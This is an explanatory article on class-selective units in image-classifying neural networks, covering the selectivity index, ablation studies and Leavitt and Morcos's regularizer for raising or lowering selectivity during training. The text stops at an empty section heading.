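# Training neural networks to have more or less class-selective units

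## What is class selectivity, and why change it during training?

A unit in an image-classifying neural network is class-selective when it responds more strongly to images of one class, such as cats, than to images of other classes. Ordinary training produces many such units, and researchers have often used them to explain how a network works, for example by describing one unit as a cat detector and another as a butterfly detector. But a network may not need class-selective units to classify well. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this directly by adding a term to the training loss, the number that training reduces, so that whole networks learned with more or less class selectivity than they otherwise would have.

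### Layers, units and activations

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and puts out one score per class, which a last step (the softmax) turns into probabilities. In between lies a stack of layers, each of which computes its output from the output of the layer before. In a fully connected layer, every neuron multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

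output = max(0, bias + sum of weight × input)

A convolutional layer does the same arithmetic with a small filter that slides across the image. AlexNet, the 2012 network that many of these studies use, has 96 filters in its first layer, each covering 11 by 11 pixels. Each filter produces a grid of activations, one per position, called a feature map or channel. Researchers studying class selectivity treat the whole feature map as one unit and average its activations to get a single number per image. In a fully connected layer, a unit is one neuron. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, the last of which has 1,000 outputs, one per class. Those outputs have to be class-selective because each one represents a class, so the interesting cases are the layers before them.

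Training consists of showing the network labelled images, computing the loss (which is high when the network gives the right class a low probability) and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. No step explicitly requires single units to specialise.

### The class selectivity index

To score a unit, one runs a set of test images through the network, records the unit's activation after the ReLU, and averages it separately over the images of each class. Each average is a class-conditional mean activation, so with ten classes a unit has ten of them. The largest, μₘₐₓ, marks the unit's preferred class. The mean response to all the other classes is μ₋ₘₐₓ. The class selectivity index (SI) compares the two:

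SI = (μₘₐₓ − μ₋ₘₐₓ) / (μₘₐₓ + μ₋ₘₐₓ + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant (10⁻⁷ in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments) that prevents division by zero when a unit is dead, meaning it outputs zero for every image. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) adapted the index from neuroscience, where researchers had long scored visual cortex neurons in much the same way.

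Suppose a unit's mean response is 3 to cats and 1 to the other classes. Its index is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. The index would be 1 if the unit responded only to cats, and 0 if it responded equally to every class. It always lies between 0 and 1 because activations after a ReLU are never negative. It depends only on the ratio of the two means, so mean responses of 300 and 100 also give 0.5. The index is far from linear in that ratio, since a threefold difference gives 0.5 but reaching 0.9 requires a nineteenfold difference.

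Morcos and colleagues noted that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low selectivity index. Suppose there are ten classes, and a unit responds with 3 to five of them and with 0 to the other five. It divides the classes perfectly in half, which is useful to any later layer, but its index is only about 0.38 because four of the nine non-preferred classes activate it as much as the preferred one does. Because of this limitation, Morcos and colleagues repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class, regardless of which classes the unit responds to. They got qualitatively similar results.

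A high score can also mislead. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, computed the index for 2,239 units in AlexNet's second-to-last layer and found 1,487 above 0.9. One of these units preferred the Monarch butterfly class, yet at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92 percent of the Monarch images did. This can easily happen with 1,000 classes. Most images leave a given unit at or near zero, so its average over the other 999 classes is very low, and a moderately higher mean for one class pushes the index towards 1. The index therefore identifies units whose average response favours a class, but many of them would be poor detectors of that class.

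The class selectivity index describes what makes a unit respond. It doesn't measure the unit's effect on the network's answer, which depends on the unit's outgoing weights. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured both in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, and showed that a highly active unit can lower the score of the class the network chooses. Researchers therefore have to intervene on the network to learn whether selective units matter.

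### What happened when researchers removed selective units

The standard intervention is ablation, which means setting a unit's output to zero in a trained network and measuring how much worse the network performs. If the network relies on selective units to classify, removing them should lower its performance more than removing other units.

Morcos and colleagues found no evidence that more selective units matter more to a network. They tested a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On MNIST, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, meaning that removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative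 correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that using them to explain how networks work might be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They removed one unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percent and on bedrooms by 15 percent. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the overall average by only about 0.06 points. Across units, selectivity was a poor predictor of the loss in overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but a good predictor of the loss on the worst-hit class. Zhou and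 colleagues also removed random directions (arbitrary weighted combinations of units), which were less specialised towards particular classes than the units themselves.

In later work from the same group, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) took a layer of 512 units and removed the 20 that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes dropped from 81.4 to 53.5 percent, where guessing gives 50, while accuracy over all scene classes barely moved (53.3 to 52.6 percent). They chose the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on ski resorts, not by selectivity index. The result therefore shows that recognising a class can depend on a few units, but not that those units respond to that class alone. The important ones detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

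Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found both patterns. They worked mainly on the fully connected layers of AlexNet and of a deeper network, VGG-19. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the median selectivity was 0.90, and the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.43. They then looked at 597 units in that layer that were more selective than the median and whose removal *improved* the network's overall loss. Removing one of these typically made the network worse on the unit's own category and slightly better on the rest. Even so, when they cut the layer down to 1,000 units, a mixture of selective and non-selective units did better than either kind alone. The selectivity scores call for some caution because they were based on only the five best-recognised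 images per category, and the largest of 1,000 averages, each over five images, will be high partly by luck.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger's *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018) did the most to explain the disagreement. They trained small fully connected networks, ranked the units by an information-theoretic counterpart of the selectivity index, and removed them cumulatively from the top or bottom of the ranking. When they ranked all units of a network together, selectivity did not predict importance, in line with Morcos and colleagues. But when they ranked each layer separately, removing the selective units generally did more harm than removing random ones, at least in ReLU networks.

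This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Selectivity tends to rise with depth. Early layers hold general, unselective features that everything later depends on, while late layers hold selective units with a lot of duplication. When the layers are pooled, the units with low selectivity are mostly those in early layers, where removing any unit harms performance.

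That reconciliation is good but incomplete. Morcos and colleagues had also computed the correlation layer by layer, and in their CIFAR-10 network it was still negative in the early layers. Batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales each unit's activations over a batch of images, may matter here. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues reported less clear results for networks trained with it. So by 2020 one could say that removing a selective unit usually reduces overall accuracy only slightly but can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes. Whether selectivity made a unit important depended on the layer, the architecture and the measure of damage.

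### What ablation cannot show

Removing units one at a time can make them look unimportant, partly because of redundancy. If two units always give the same output, removing either one changes little, because the other still carries the information. In one layer of 500 units, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the top-ranked units to destroy the network's ability to classify, although 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise attributes the robustness of a small network to several units representing the same features.

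Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this general difficulty to the method's underlying idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. When several causes are each sufficient, the effect would still happen if any one were absent, so the method misses them all.

Even without exact duplicates, other components in a language model often appear to make up for an ablated one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traced much of this to components that counteract the ablated one in the intact network. Removing that component also weakens their counteracting effect, so the output falls by less than the component had been contributing. A small effect of ablation is therefore weak evidence that a unit was unimportant.

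Removing more units at once helps with redundancy, but ablation still acts on a finished network, whose other weights were all learned with the ablated unit present. If performance drops, the trained network relied on that unit, but this doesn't rule out that training could have found an equally good solution without selective units. If performance holds up, selective units might still have been useful earlier in training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, point out that the earlier studies had ablated units only at the end of training.

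Ablation removes everything a unit does, not just its selectivity, so the experiment never varies selectivity alone. Because ablation can only remove selectivity, it also cannot show whether a network with *more* selective units would classify better. Leavitt and Morcos repeated these points in a position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), where they used single-unit studies as a cautionary example of researchers trusting intuition beyond what the evidence supported.

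One could try to change selectivity indirectly by training networks with or without batch normalization, since Morcos and colleagues had found that networks trained with it have noticeably less selective units. But batch normalization also speeds up training and makes very deep networks trainable, so a difference in accuracy between the two kinds of network could have many causes.

Leavitt and Morcos instead made selectivity part of what training optimises. This is possible because the index is differentiable, meaning that one can compute how a small change in any weight would change it. Their selectivity regularizer is a term in the loss that depends on the network's mean index, and the regularization scale α sets its strength and direction. A negative α pushes selectivity down, a positive α pushes it up, and an α of zero leaves training unchanged. If a network trained with a negative α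 classifies just as well as one trained normally, it did not need to learn selective units. This inference depends on how well the index captures class information, though. A network might score low and still encode class information in units that respond to several classes, or across combinations of units that no single-unit measure would detect.

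## How does the selectivity regularizer work?

Leavitt and Morcos started from the standard loss for image classification and subtracted one term from it:

loss = −Σ_c y_c log(ŷ_c) − α μ_SI

The first part of the loss is the cross-entropy. For each class c, ŷ_c is the probability the network gives to c, and y_c is 1 if c is the correct class and 0 otherwise. Only the term for the correct class remains, so the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of that class's probability. It is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The second part is the selectivity regularizer, in which μ_SI is the network's mean class selectivity index and α is the regularization scale.

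A negative α lowers selectivity because the regularizer has a minus sign in front of α. When α is −1, the regularizer adds μ_SI to the loss, so training can reduce the loss by making units less selective.

Because μ_SI lies between 0 and 1, the regularizer changes the loss by at most |α|. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3, and one that guesses evenly among 200 classes has 5.3, so an α of −1 is moderate by comparison. At ±100, the largest values Leavitt and Morcos tried, the regularizer can be many times larger than the cross-entropy, so poor accuracy would be much less surprising there than at ±0.1.

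### Which units count, and how much

The mean index comes from two averages, one inside the other:

μ_SI = (1/L) Σ_l (1/U) Σ_u SI_u

The inner sum averages the index over the U units of one layer, and the outer sum averages the results over the L layers. Averaging within each layer first matters because later layers usually have more units. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, has a first layer followed by four groups of four convolutional layers, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 units per layer. A simple average over all the units in those groups would give the last group 53 percent of the weight and the first only 7 percent. Averaging by layer gives each group 25 percent. Selectivity also tends to rise with depth, so a simple average would mostly reflect the late layers. However, averaging by layer makes a single unit in a 64-unit layer count eight times as much as one in a 512-unit layer.

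Ranadive and colleagues later applied the regularizer to ResNet-50 on ImageNet and averaged a little differently. ResNet-50 consists mostly of four modules, which have three, four, six and three blocks of layers. They averaged over the blocks in each module and then over the modules, so a block in the six-block module counts half as much as one in a three-block module. The same α therefore doesn't put the same pressure on a unit in the two studies, and its values should be compared with care.

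Leavitt and Morcos excluded the output layer from the regularizer and from all their measurements. Each output has to respond to its own class, so penalising selectivity there would directly oppose the cross-entropy loss. The raw output scores also don't pass through a ReLU, so they can be negative, which makes the index meaningless. For example, means of 2 and −1 would give an index of 3.

### Why the index had to be differentiable

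Training changes each weight according to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, so a selectivity measure can affect training only if it is differentiable.

Many measures of selectivity can't be used as a regularizer because they don't provide a gradient that shows which way to change the weights. Precision, for example, is the share of a unit's N most strongly activating images that belong to the most common class among them. If 60 of the top 100 images show cats, the precision is 0.6. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the same 100 images at the top, so the precision stays at 0.6 and its derivative is zero. Occasionally one image displaces another and the precision jumps, and at that point the derivative is undefined.

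Precision is still useful as a check because the regularizer doesn't optimise it. Leavitt and Morcos found that networks trained with a negative α had a lower selectivity index and lower precision, and that their units carried less mutual information about the class. They rejected some other measures even as checks because those relate a unit's activity to the network's accuracy, and a measure of selectivity that already includes accuracy can't be used to test whether selectivity affects accuracy.

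The class selectivity index isn't the only differentiable choice. Leavitt and Morcos also built a regularizer from d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure of how well one can tell two distributions apart:

d′ = (μₘₐₓ − μ₋ₘₐₓ) / √(½(σ²ₘₐₓ + σ²₋ₘₐₓ) + ε)

d′ has the same numerator as the index, but its denominator contains the variance of the responses (σ²) instead of their size. A unit with mean responses of 3 and 1 has an index of 0.5 no matter how much its responses vary from image to image, but its d′ is high only if they vary little. The two measures ranked units similarly, with rank correlations of 0.83 in ResNet-18 and 0.90 in ResNet-20, a smaller network for CIFAR-10.

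### The gradient of the index

Write a for a unit's mean response to its preferred class and b for its mean response to the rest. Without the tiny constant ε, the index is (a − b) / (a + b), and the quotient rule gives its two derivatives:

∂SI/∂a = [(a + b) − (a − b)] / (a + b)² = 2b / (a + b)²

∂SI/∂b = [−(a + b) − (a − b)] / (a + b)² = −2a / (a + b)²

For a unit with a mean response of a = 3 to its preferred class and b = 1 to the other classes, the derivatives of the selectivity index with respect to a and b are 0.125 and −0.375. Raising b by 0.1 lowers the index by almost 0.04, while lowering a by 0.1 lowers it by only about 0.01. In general, the index is a/b times as sensitive to b as to a. A penalty on selectivity therefore pushes up a unit's average response to the other classes more strongly than it pushes down its response to the preferred class.

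The pressure on the other classes, however, is spread over many images, so each one receives little of it. With ten equally common classes, b is averaged across nine times as many images as a, so each of those images receives only a ninth of the −0.375, about a third of what each image of the preferred class receives. With 200 classes, an image of the preferred class receives about 66 times as much pressure as an image of any other class.

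Because the index depends only on the ratio of the two means, multiplying all of a unit's activations by the same positive number k leaves it unchanged:

(ka − kb) / (ka + kb) = (a − b) / (a + b)

The derivatives agree. If a and b both grow by a small fraction t, the index changes by t(2ab − 2ab) / (a + b)², which is zero. Training therefore can't lower the regularizer just by shrinking every activation, as it could if the penalty were on the plain difference a − b. (Adding a constant is another matter: moving the means from 3 and 1 to 4 and 2 lowers the index from 0.5 to 0.33.)

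A one percent change in the ratio a/b changes the index by 0.01 × 2ab / (a + b)². This is 0.005 for an unselective unit, 0.004 for a unit with an index of 0.5, and 0.001 for a unit with an index of 0.9, so the regularizer has the least effect on the units that are already most selective.

If a unit outputs zero for every image outside its preferred class, then b = 0 and the index is 1. The derivative of the index with respect to a is then zero. The derivative with respect to b is nonzero, but it can't reach the unit's weights because a ReLU passes no gradient back where its output is zero. The regularizer therefore can't make the unit less selective until something else, such as the cross-entropy or a change in earlier layers, makes the unit respond to other images.

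Leavitt and Morcos describe the same problem in dead units, which receive no gradient from any part of the loss. A dead unit has a selectivity index of 0, so it counts in the average as if it were perfectly unselective.

### One training step

Each update of the weights uses a minibatch, a small random sample of the training images. Take ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with α = −1 and minibatches of 256 images. One step goes like this:

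1. The network processes the 256 images. For each hidden unit and each image, the program averages the activations over the feature map, after the ReLU. Every unit now has 256 numbers.
2. The program groups those numbers by the images' labels and averages each group, which gives each unit ten class means. The largest is a, and the mean of the other nine is b.
3. It computes each unit's index, averages within layers and then across layers, and adds the result to the average cross-entropy of the minibatch.
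4. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, finds the derivative of this total with respect to every weight.
5. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the total.

The regularizer depends only on hidden units, so the output layer's weights get their gradient from the cross-entropy alone. A weight in an early layer also gets gradient from the index of its own unit and of every later unit it influences. The contribution from any single unit's index is small. For example, ResNet-20 has 19 hidden layers, with 16 units in the first, so the index of one unit in that layer enters the loss with a weight of 1/304.

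A unit's preferred class can change during training, even from one minibatch to the next, because the program picks the largest class mean afresh each time.

The regularizer can slow training down. Leavitt and Morcos counted the epochs (passes through the training images) a network needed to reach 95 percent of its best test accuracy. For ResNet-18, the median was 35 without the regularizer and as high as 51 with α between −2 and 1. Their schedule cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at epochs 35 and 50. Both medians are close to these cuts, so the slower networks probably needed the second cut to reach that accuracy, rather than learning more slowly throughout. For ResNet-20, the median was 45 epochs, and values of α between −2 and 0.7 made no clear difference.

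### Estimating the index from a minibatch

The cross-entropy is an average over images, so a minibatch gives an unbiased estimate of it. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the errors cancel over many steps. A single image has no selectivity index, so the index can't be averaged over images in the same way, and its estimate from a minibatch depends on how many images of each class the minibatch contains.

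Leavitt and Morcos, and Ranadive and colleagues, published their minibatch sizes, which we can use to estimate the number of images per class in each minibatch. The last two columns below are calculated from those settings, assuming that minibatches are random and classes are equally common. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images.

| Network and dataset | Classes | Minibatch size | Images per class | Average number of classes absent |
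|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 and VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 256 | 26 | 0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 4,096 | 20 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 1,400 | 7 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,000 | 256 | 0.26 | 774 |

Even with 20 or more images per class, the estimate tends to be too high. A unit whose responses vary from image to image but are unrelated to class has a true index of 0, but its class means in a minibatch will differ by chance, and a is the largest of them. If the responses follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, the estimated index will be around 0.15 in the CIFAR-10 setting and around 0.25 in the ResNet-18 setting. Real units may well vary less, which would shrink these numbers. But the error always has the same sign, so it doesn't cancel over many steps. A negative α therefore also discourages a unit, at least slightly,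 from varying between images of the same class.

The selectivity values that Leavitt and Morcos report for trained networks aren't affected by this in the same way, because they computed them over the entire test set. The test set has 1,000 images per class for CIFAR-10, but only 50 for Tiny ImageNet.

Estimating selectivity from a minibatch is much harder on ImageNet. A minibatch of 256 images contains only about 226 of the 1,000 classes, and nearly 90 percent of those appear only once. A unit's true preferred class is missing from 77 percent of minibatches. In those minibatches, the class treated as preferred is whichever other class produced the strongest response, usually from a single image. For the imaginary unit with no selectivity, the estimate would be around 0.7 even if the program ignored the absent classes.

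A class with no images has no defined mean activation, and how the program handles such classes can change the index a lot. Suppose a unit responds with exactly 1 to every image. If the program averages only over the classes present, the index is correctly 0. If it counts the absent classes as zeros, b falls to 225/999, or about 0.23, and the index rises to 0.63.

Neither Leavitt and Morcos nor Ranadive and colleagues specify which they did, and neither paper links to code for the regularizer. This hardly matters for Leavitt and Morcos, because their minibatches almost always contained every class, except with ResNet-50, where about one minibatch in six would have lacked a class. Ranadive and colleagues also don't specify how they estimated the index during training, but they presumably computed it on each minibatch too, since they adopted the existing regularizer.

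The regularizer lowered selectivity. The index, measured separately on 50,000 validation images (50 per class), clearly fell in the regularized modules. But if the penalty's estimate of selectivity came from single minibatches, the penalty mostly discouraged units from responding strongly to any one image, whatever its class. Some of its effect on learning could then come from suppressing strong responses in general.

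A larger minibatch would help, but matching the 20 images per class used in the ResNet-18 experiments would take about 20,000 ImageNet images per step. One could instead keep running averages of each class's mean response across minibatches, but these would include responses computed with slightly outdated weights.

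## Can a network classify as well with less selective units?

In most cases, a network can classify as well, or nearly as well, with less selective units. Leavitt and Morcos found that they could reduce mean selectivity to a third of its usual level or less in three networks while losing at most about one percentage point of accuracy. On one dataset, a smaller reduction made networks more accurate. This improvement is their most surprising result, but it has the weakest support.

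### The suppression experiments

They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet-20 and a slightly shortened VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy varies slightly between networks trained with identical settings, so they trained 20 copies of each network from different random seeds for every value of α (5 copies for ResNet-50). The values ran from −0.1 to −100, or only to −1 for ResNet-50, and the penalty applied to all hidden layers throughout training. For each copy, they kept the weights from the epoch with the best validation accuracy and measured accuracy on separate test images.

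Morcos and colleagues had found that networks with less selective units tended to do better on new images. Leavitt and Morcos set out in advance what each result of penalizing selectivity would mean. If low selectivity caused the better performance, accuracy should rise. If networks need selective units, accuracy should fall, and if selectivity is only a by-product of training, accuracy shouldn't change.

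| Network and dataset | Usual mean selectivity | Mean selectivity with penalty | Reduction | Change in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 (α = −1) | 1.6-fold | +2.0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 (α = −3) | 3-fold | none detected |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | 2.5-fold | none detected |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | 20-fold | about −2 |
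| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | 5-fold | −0.5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.03 | 10-fold | about −1 |

A unit with an index of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the average of the others. A unit at 0.22 responds about 1.6 times as strongly, and one at 0.01 responds only 2 percent more strongly.

In ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 51.57 percent without the penalty to 53.60 percent at α = −1, which is about 200 more correct answers on 10,000 test images. The uncertainty on each figure was less than 0.2 points, so variation between random seeds can't explain the difference. Every value of α tested from −0.1 to −2.5 gave a statistically significant gain. At α = −3, accuracy was back at the baseline, and as α decreased below −3.5, accuracy fell increasingly far below the baseline. ResNet-50 gained about 1 point.

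Neither CIFAR-10 network became more accurate. ResNet-20 kept its accuracy under mild penalties, and its first statistically significant loss came at α = −1, where mean selectivity was 0.07. VGG-16 lost a little accuracy even at α = −0.1, the weakest penalty tested.

### Unnecessary, excessive or harmful?

The paper's title calls selectivity harmful. Two weaker conclusions are also possible, that networks don't need selectivity or that they learn more of it than they need. The experiments support the three claims to different degrees.

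The best-supported claim is that a network can classify well without much selectivity in its hidden units. ResNet-20 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its mean selectivity index fell to a twentieth of its usual value. Its accuracy is normally between 90 and 91 percent, so that loss raised the number of errors by about a fifth. Still, a network that relied on its units to act as class detectors should have done far worse.

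A unit with an index near zero can still carry useful information about class, though. Suppose a unit's mean response is 3 for cats and 1 for everything else. If training adds 100 to all its responses, its index drops from 0.5 to about 0.01, but the gap between cats and the rest stays the same. The extra 100 needn't affect the next layer, because all four networks use batch normalization, which subtracts the average from each unit's summed input and so removes any constant.

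Adding a constant can't be all that happened, because the penalty also lowered the units' precision and their mutual information with the class, and a constant changes neither. But a 20-fold fall in the index may well overstate how much class information the units lost.

Whether networks learn more selectivity than they need depends on the network, but ResNet-20 clearly does. Leavitt and Morcos write that it learns more than three times the amount required for maximum accuracy. This slightly overstates their result, because accuracy had already dropped significantly by the time selectivity had fallen threefold. The 2.5-fold reduction in their abstract is the safer figure, though they could have missed a small loss in accuracy even where they report "no impact". They used the Bonferroni correction because they tested many values of α at once, and it reduces false positives but makes small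 real losses harder to detect.

Strictly speaking, VGG-16 is a counterexample to the claim that a network can classify as well with less selective units, since any reduction in selectivity lowered its accuracy. But a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by only half a point, and many researchers would consider the remaining selectivity unnecessary in practice.

The claim that lowering selectivity *improves* a network rests on results from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, both trained on Tiny ImageNet. In the first version of their paper, Leavitt and Morcos tested only the two CIFAR-10 networks and reported no improvement. They reported the gain after adding Tiny ImageNet.

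They suggest that VGG-16 may have behaved differently from ResNet-20 because it is naturally more selective, with a mean index of 0.35 instead of 0.22. But ResNet-18 also starts at 0.35, and a weak penalty helps it. A mean index of 0.35 therefore isn't too high in general. (The two values aren't strictly comparable, since chance inflates the index more on Tiny ImageNet, which has fewer test images per class.)

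### Early and late layers

Leavitt and Morcos also trained networks with the penalty on only the first three layers or only the last three. In ResNet-18, the penalty on the first three layers raised accuracy to about 52 percent at best. The penalty on the last three raised it by less than half a point at α = −0.2, and that gain had disappeared by α = −0.4. Neither version reproduced the full 2-point gain. In ResNet-20, the penalty on the first three layers had little or no effect, while the penalty on the last three lowered accuracy.

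They concluded that selectivity is less necessary, or more detrimental, in early layers than in late ones. This makes sense, because early layers compute general features, where a preference for one class is unlikely to be much use, while the class outputs can easily build on selective units in the last hidden layers.

However, the comparison isn't entirely even, because late layers start out more selective. Without a penalty, the mean index is roughly 0.4 in the last three layers of both networks, compared with roughly 0.25 in the first three layers of ResNet-18 and 0.13 in the first three of ResNet-20. A penalty on late layers therefore removes more selectivity, and some of the greater loss of accuracy could come from this larger change to the network.

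The same α is also probably stronger when the regularizer is restricted to three layers. ResNet-18 has 17 hidden layers, and in the original regularizer each contributes a seventeenth of the mean index. If the restricted version averages over only three layers, as seems likely, each contributes a third, so the same α has almost six times the effect on each unit in those layers. An α of −0.2 on the last three layers would then regularize them about as strongly as an α of −1.1 on the whole network. The gain from late layers may therefore hold over a wider range of regularization strengths than the α values suggest.

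### Training time

Every network trained for the same number of epochs, so a penalty can change accuracy just by slowing training. For α down to −2, the delays were moderate at most. With stronger penalties, networks took more than one and a half times as long as usual to reach 95 percent of their own best accuracy, or the time varied widely between copies.

For ResNet-18, one and a half times as long means about epoch 53 of 90. Many epochs remained, but the schedule had already cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its initial value, so a network that was still behind could only change slowly. Part of the loss in accuracy at α = −3.5 and below could therefore come from this fixed schedule and not from a lack of selective units. Tuning the schedule separately for each α would show how much. The slowdown can't explain the gain at α = −1, since slower learning would be expected to reduce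 accuracy.

### Is the gain specific to selectivity?

Many additions to training that have nothing to do with class selectivity improve accuracy on new images. The standard example is weight decay, which penalises large weights and so discourages a network from memorising its training images. Such additions, called regularizers, tend to help most when there are few training images or when the rest of the training recipe leaves room for improvement. The selectivity penalty could be one more regularizer, in which case the gain would be little evidence of whether selective units are harmful.

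The ResNet-18 baseline probably left room for improvement. Leavitt and Morcos had 90,000 training images for Tiny ImageNet after setting aside validation images, or 450 per class, compared with about 4,500 per class for CIFAR-10. With minibatches of 4,096 images, each epoch had only 22 weight updates, so the full 90 epochs had about 2,000. ResNet-20 got about 35,000. A common rule of thumb is to raise the learning rate in proportion to the minibatch size, which partly makes up for having fewer updates, but both networks started at a learning rate of 0.1. Leavitt and Morcos also don't mention data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping or flipping training images to add variety. All the networks used the same weight decay, 0.0001.

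ResNet-50 fits this explanation too. It trained on the same images in smaller minibatches, which gave it about 5,800 updates, and it gained 1 point, compared with 2 for ResNet-18. The CIFAR-10 networks, with the most updates and the most images per class, gained nothing. One would expect this pattern if the penalty were making up for a weak baseline, but four networks that differ in several ways can't establish a trend.

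Rewarding selectivity on the same scale as the penalty lowers accuracy in every network. This is some evidence that the gain from penalizing selectivity doesn't come from just any extra term in the loss.

The closest thing to a control is the penalty on d′, a related measure that accounts for the spread of a unit's responses. This penalty makes single units worse at distinguishing their preferred class from the others, but it didn't improve ResNet-18's accuracy at any strength, unlike the penalty on the index.

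Neither explanation easily accounts for this result. The d′ penalty should have helped if any penalty on class-specific responses works as a useful regularizer, and also if class-specific responses in single units hold ResNet-18 back. Leavitt and Morcos emphasise that lowering d′ does much less damage than raising it, which supports the claim that networks don't need much class information in single units, but not the claim that they do better with less.

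The difference between the two penalties may help explain the accuracy gain. A unit can lower its selectivity index by adding a constant to all its responses, which does not change d′. It can lower d′ by responding more erratically to images of the same class, whereas the index penalty, estimated from about 20 images per class, slightly discourages erratic responses. So the accuracy gain might come from steadier responses, or from units that are active for more images, with lower selectivity as a side effect. This is speculative, but one could test it by directly penalising variation between images of the same class and checking whether accuracy rises as much.

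A more basic test would be to tune the baseline first, trying several values of weight decay, a higher learning rate, longer training and data augmentation, and then add the selectivity penalty to the best combination. If the 2-point gain remained, selectivity would be a much more plausible cause. Leavitt and Morcos didn't run this comparison, and no later study appears to have done so. They leave open whether the regularizer is useful as a general tool for improving accuracy, which they defer to future work. In the one published test on full ImageNet, Ranadive and colleagues found that an α of −1 on the early and middle modules of ResNet-50 made little difference to accuracy.

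## What happens when units are pushed to be more selective?

Pushing units to be more selective lowers a network's accuracy, usually by far more than pushing them equally hard to be less selective. Leavitt and Morcos did not expect this. They suspected selectivity might be sufficient for good performance, even if it wasn't necessary, because selective units are so common in brains and artificial networks. If it were sufficient, a positive α should have raised accuracy or left it unchanged.

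### How much accuracy falls

The experiments used the same networks and datasets as for the penalty, and α ranged from 0.1 to 100 (to 1 for ResNet-50). All four networks performed worse. In ResNet-18 and VGG-16, the decline was already statistically significant at α = 0.1, the smallest value tested. In ResNet-20, it became significant at 0.2.

ResNet-20, normally about 90 percent accurate, lost about 5 points by α = 0.7. Its accuracy fell to about 60 percent at α = 2 and 30 percent at α = 5, where random guessing would score 10 percent. Penalizing selectivity at α = −2 lowered the same network's accuracy by about half a point. ResNet-18 declined more slowly at first. It was 6 points less accurate at α = 2 than at α = −2, but by α = 5 its accuracy had dropped to about 25 percent, half its usual level.

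Leavitt and Morcos describe trained networks as "perched precariously at a performance cliff", with as much selectivity as they can have without hurting performance. If there is a cliff, it occurs at different levels of selectivity in different networks. After ordinary training, VGG-16 has a mean selectivity index of 0.35 and ResNet-20 has a mean of 0.22, yet they classify CIFAR-10 about equally well.

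### Early and late layers

Increasing selectivity in the last three hidden layers immediately lowered accuracy in both ResNet-18 and ResNet-20. Leavitt and Morcos had thought it might help, because the output layer that follows has to be class-selective anyway.

One likely reason is that the output layer doesn't need selective inputs. It computes weighted sums, so it can combine units that each respond to several classes. If a unit responds equally to five of ten classes, the output layer can use it to help separate those five from the other five, but a positive α pushes the unit to respond to only one.

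Raising selectivity in the first three layers also lowered accuracy immediately, but by much less. In Leavitt and Morcos's plots, even α = 5 lowers accuracy by only about 3 points in ResNet-18 and about 5 in ResNet-20, while the same α on the last three layers lowers it by tens of points in each network. The early layers of ResNet-18 became extremely selective, with a mean index of around 0.9 instead of the usual 0.25.

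This complicates the paper's conclusion from the penalty experiments that selectivity is less necessary or more detrimental in early layers. "Less necessary" still fits, but if selectivity were more detrimental there, adding it should have done more damage in early layers than in late ones. Perhaps any change to early layers does less damage because many later layers can adapt to it, while only the output layer can adapt to changes in the last three.

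### Do the units die?

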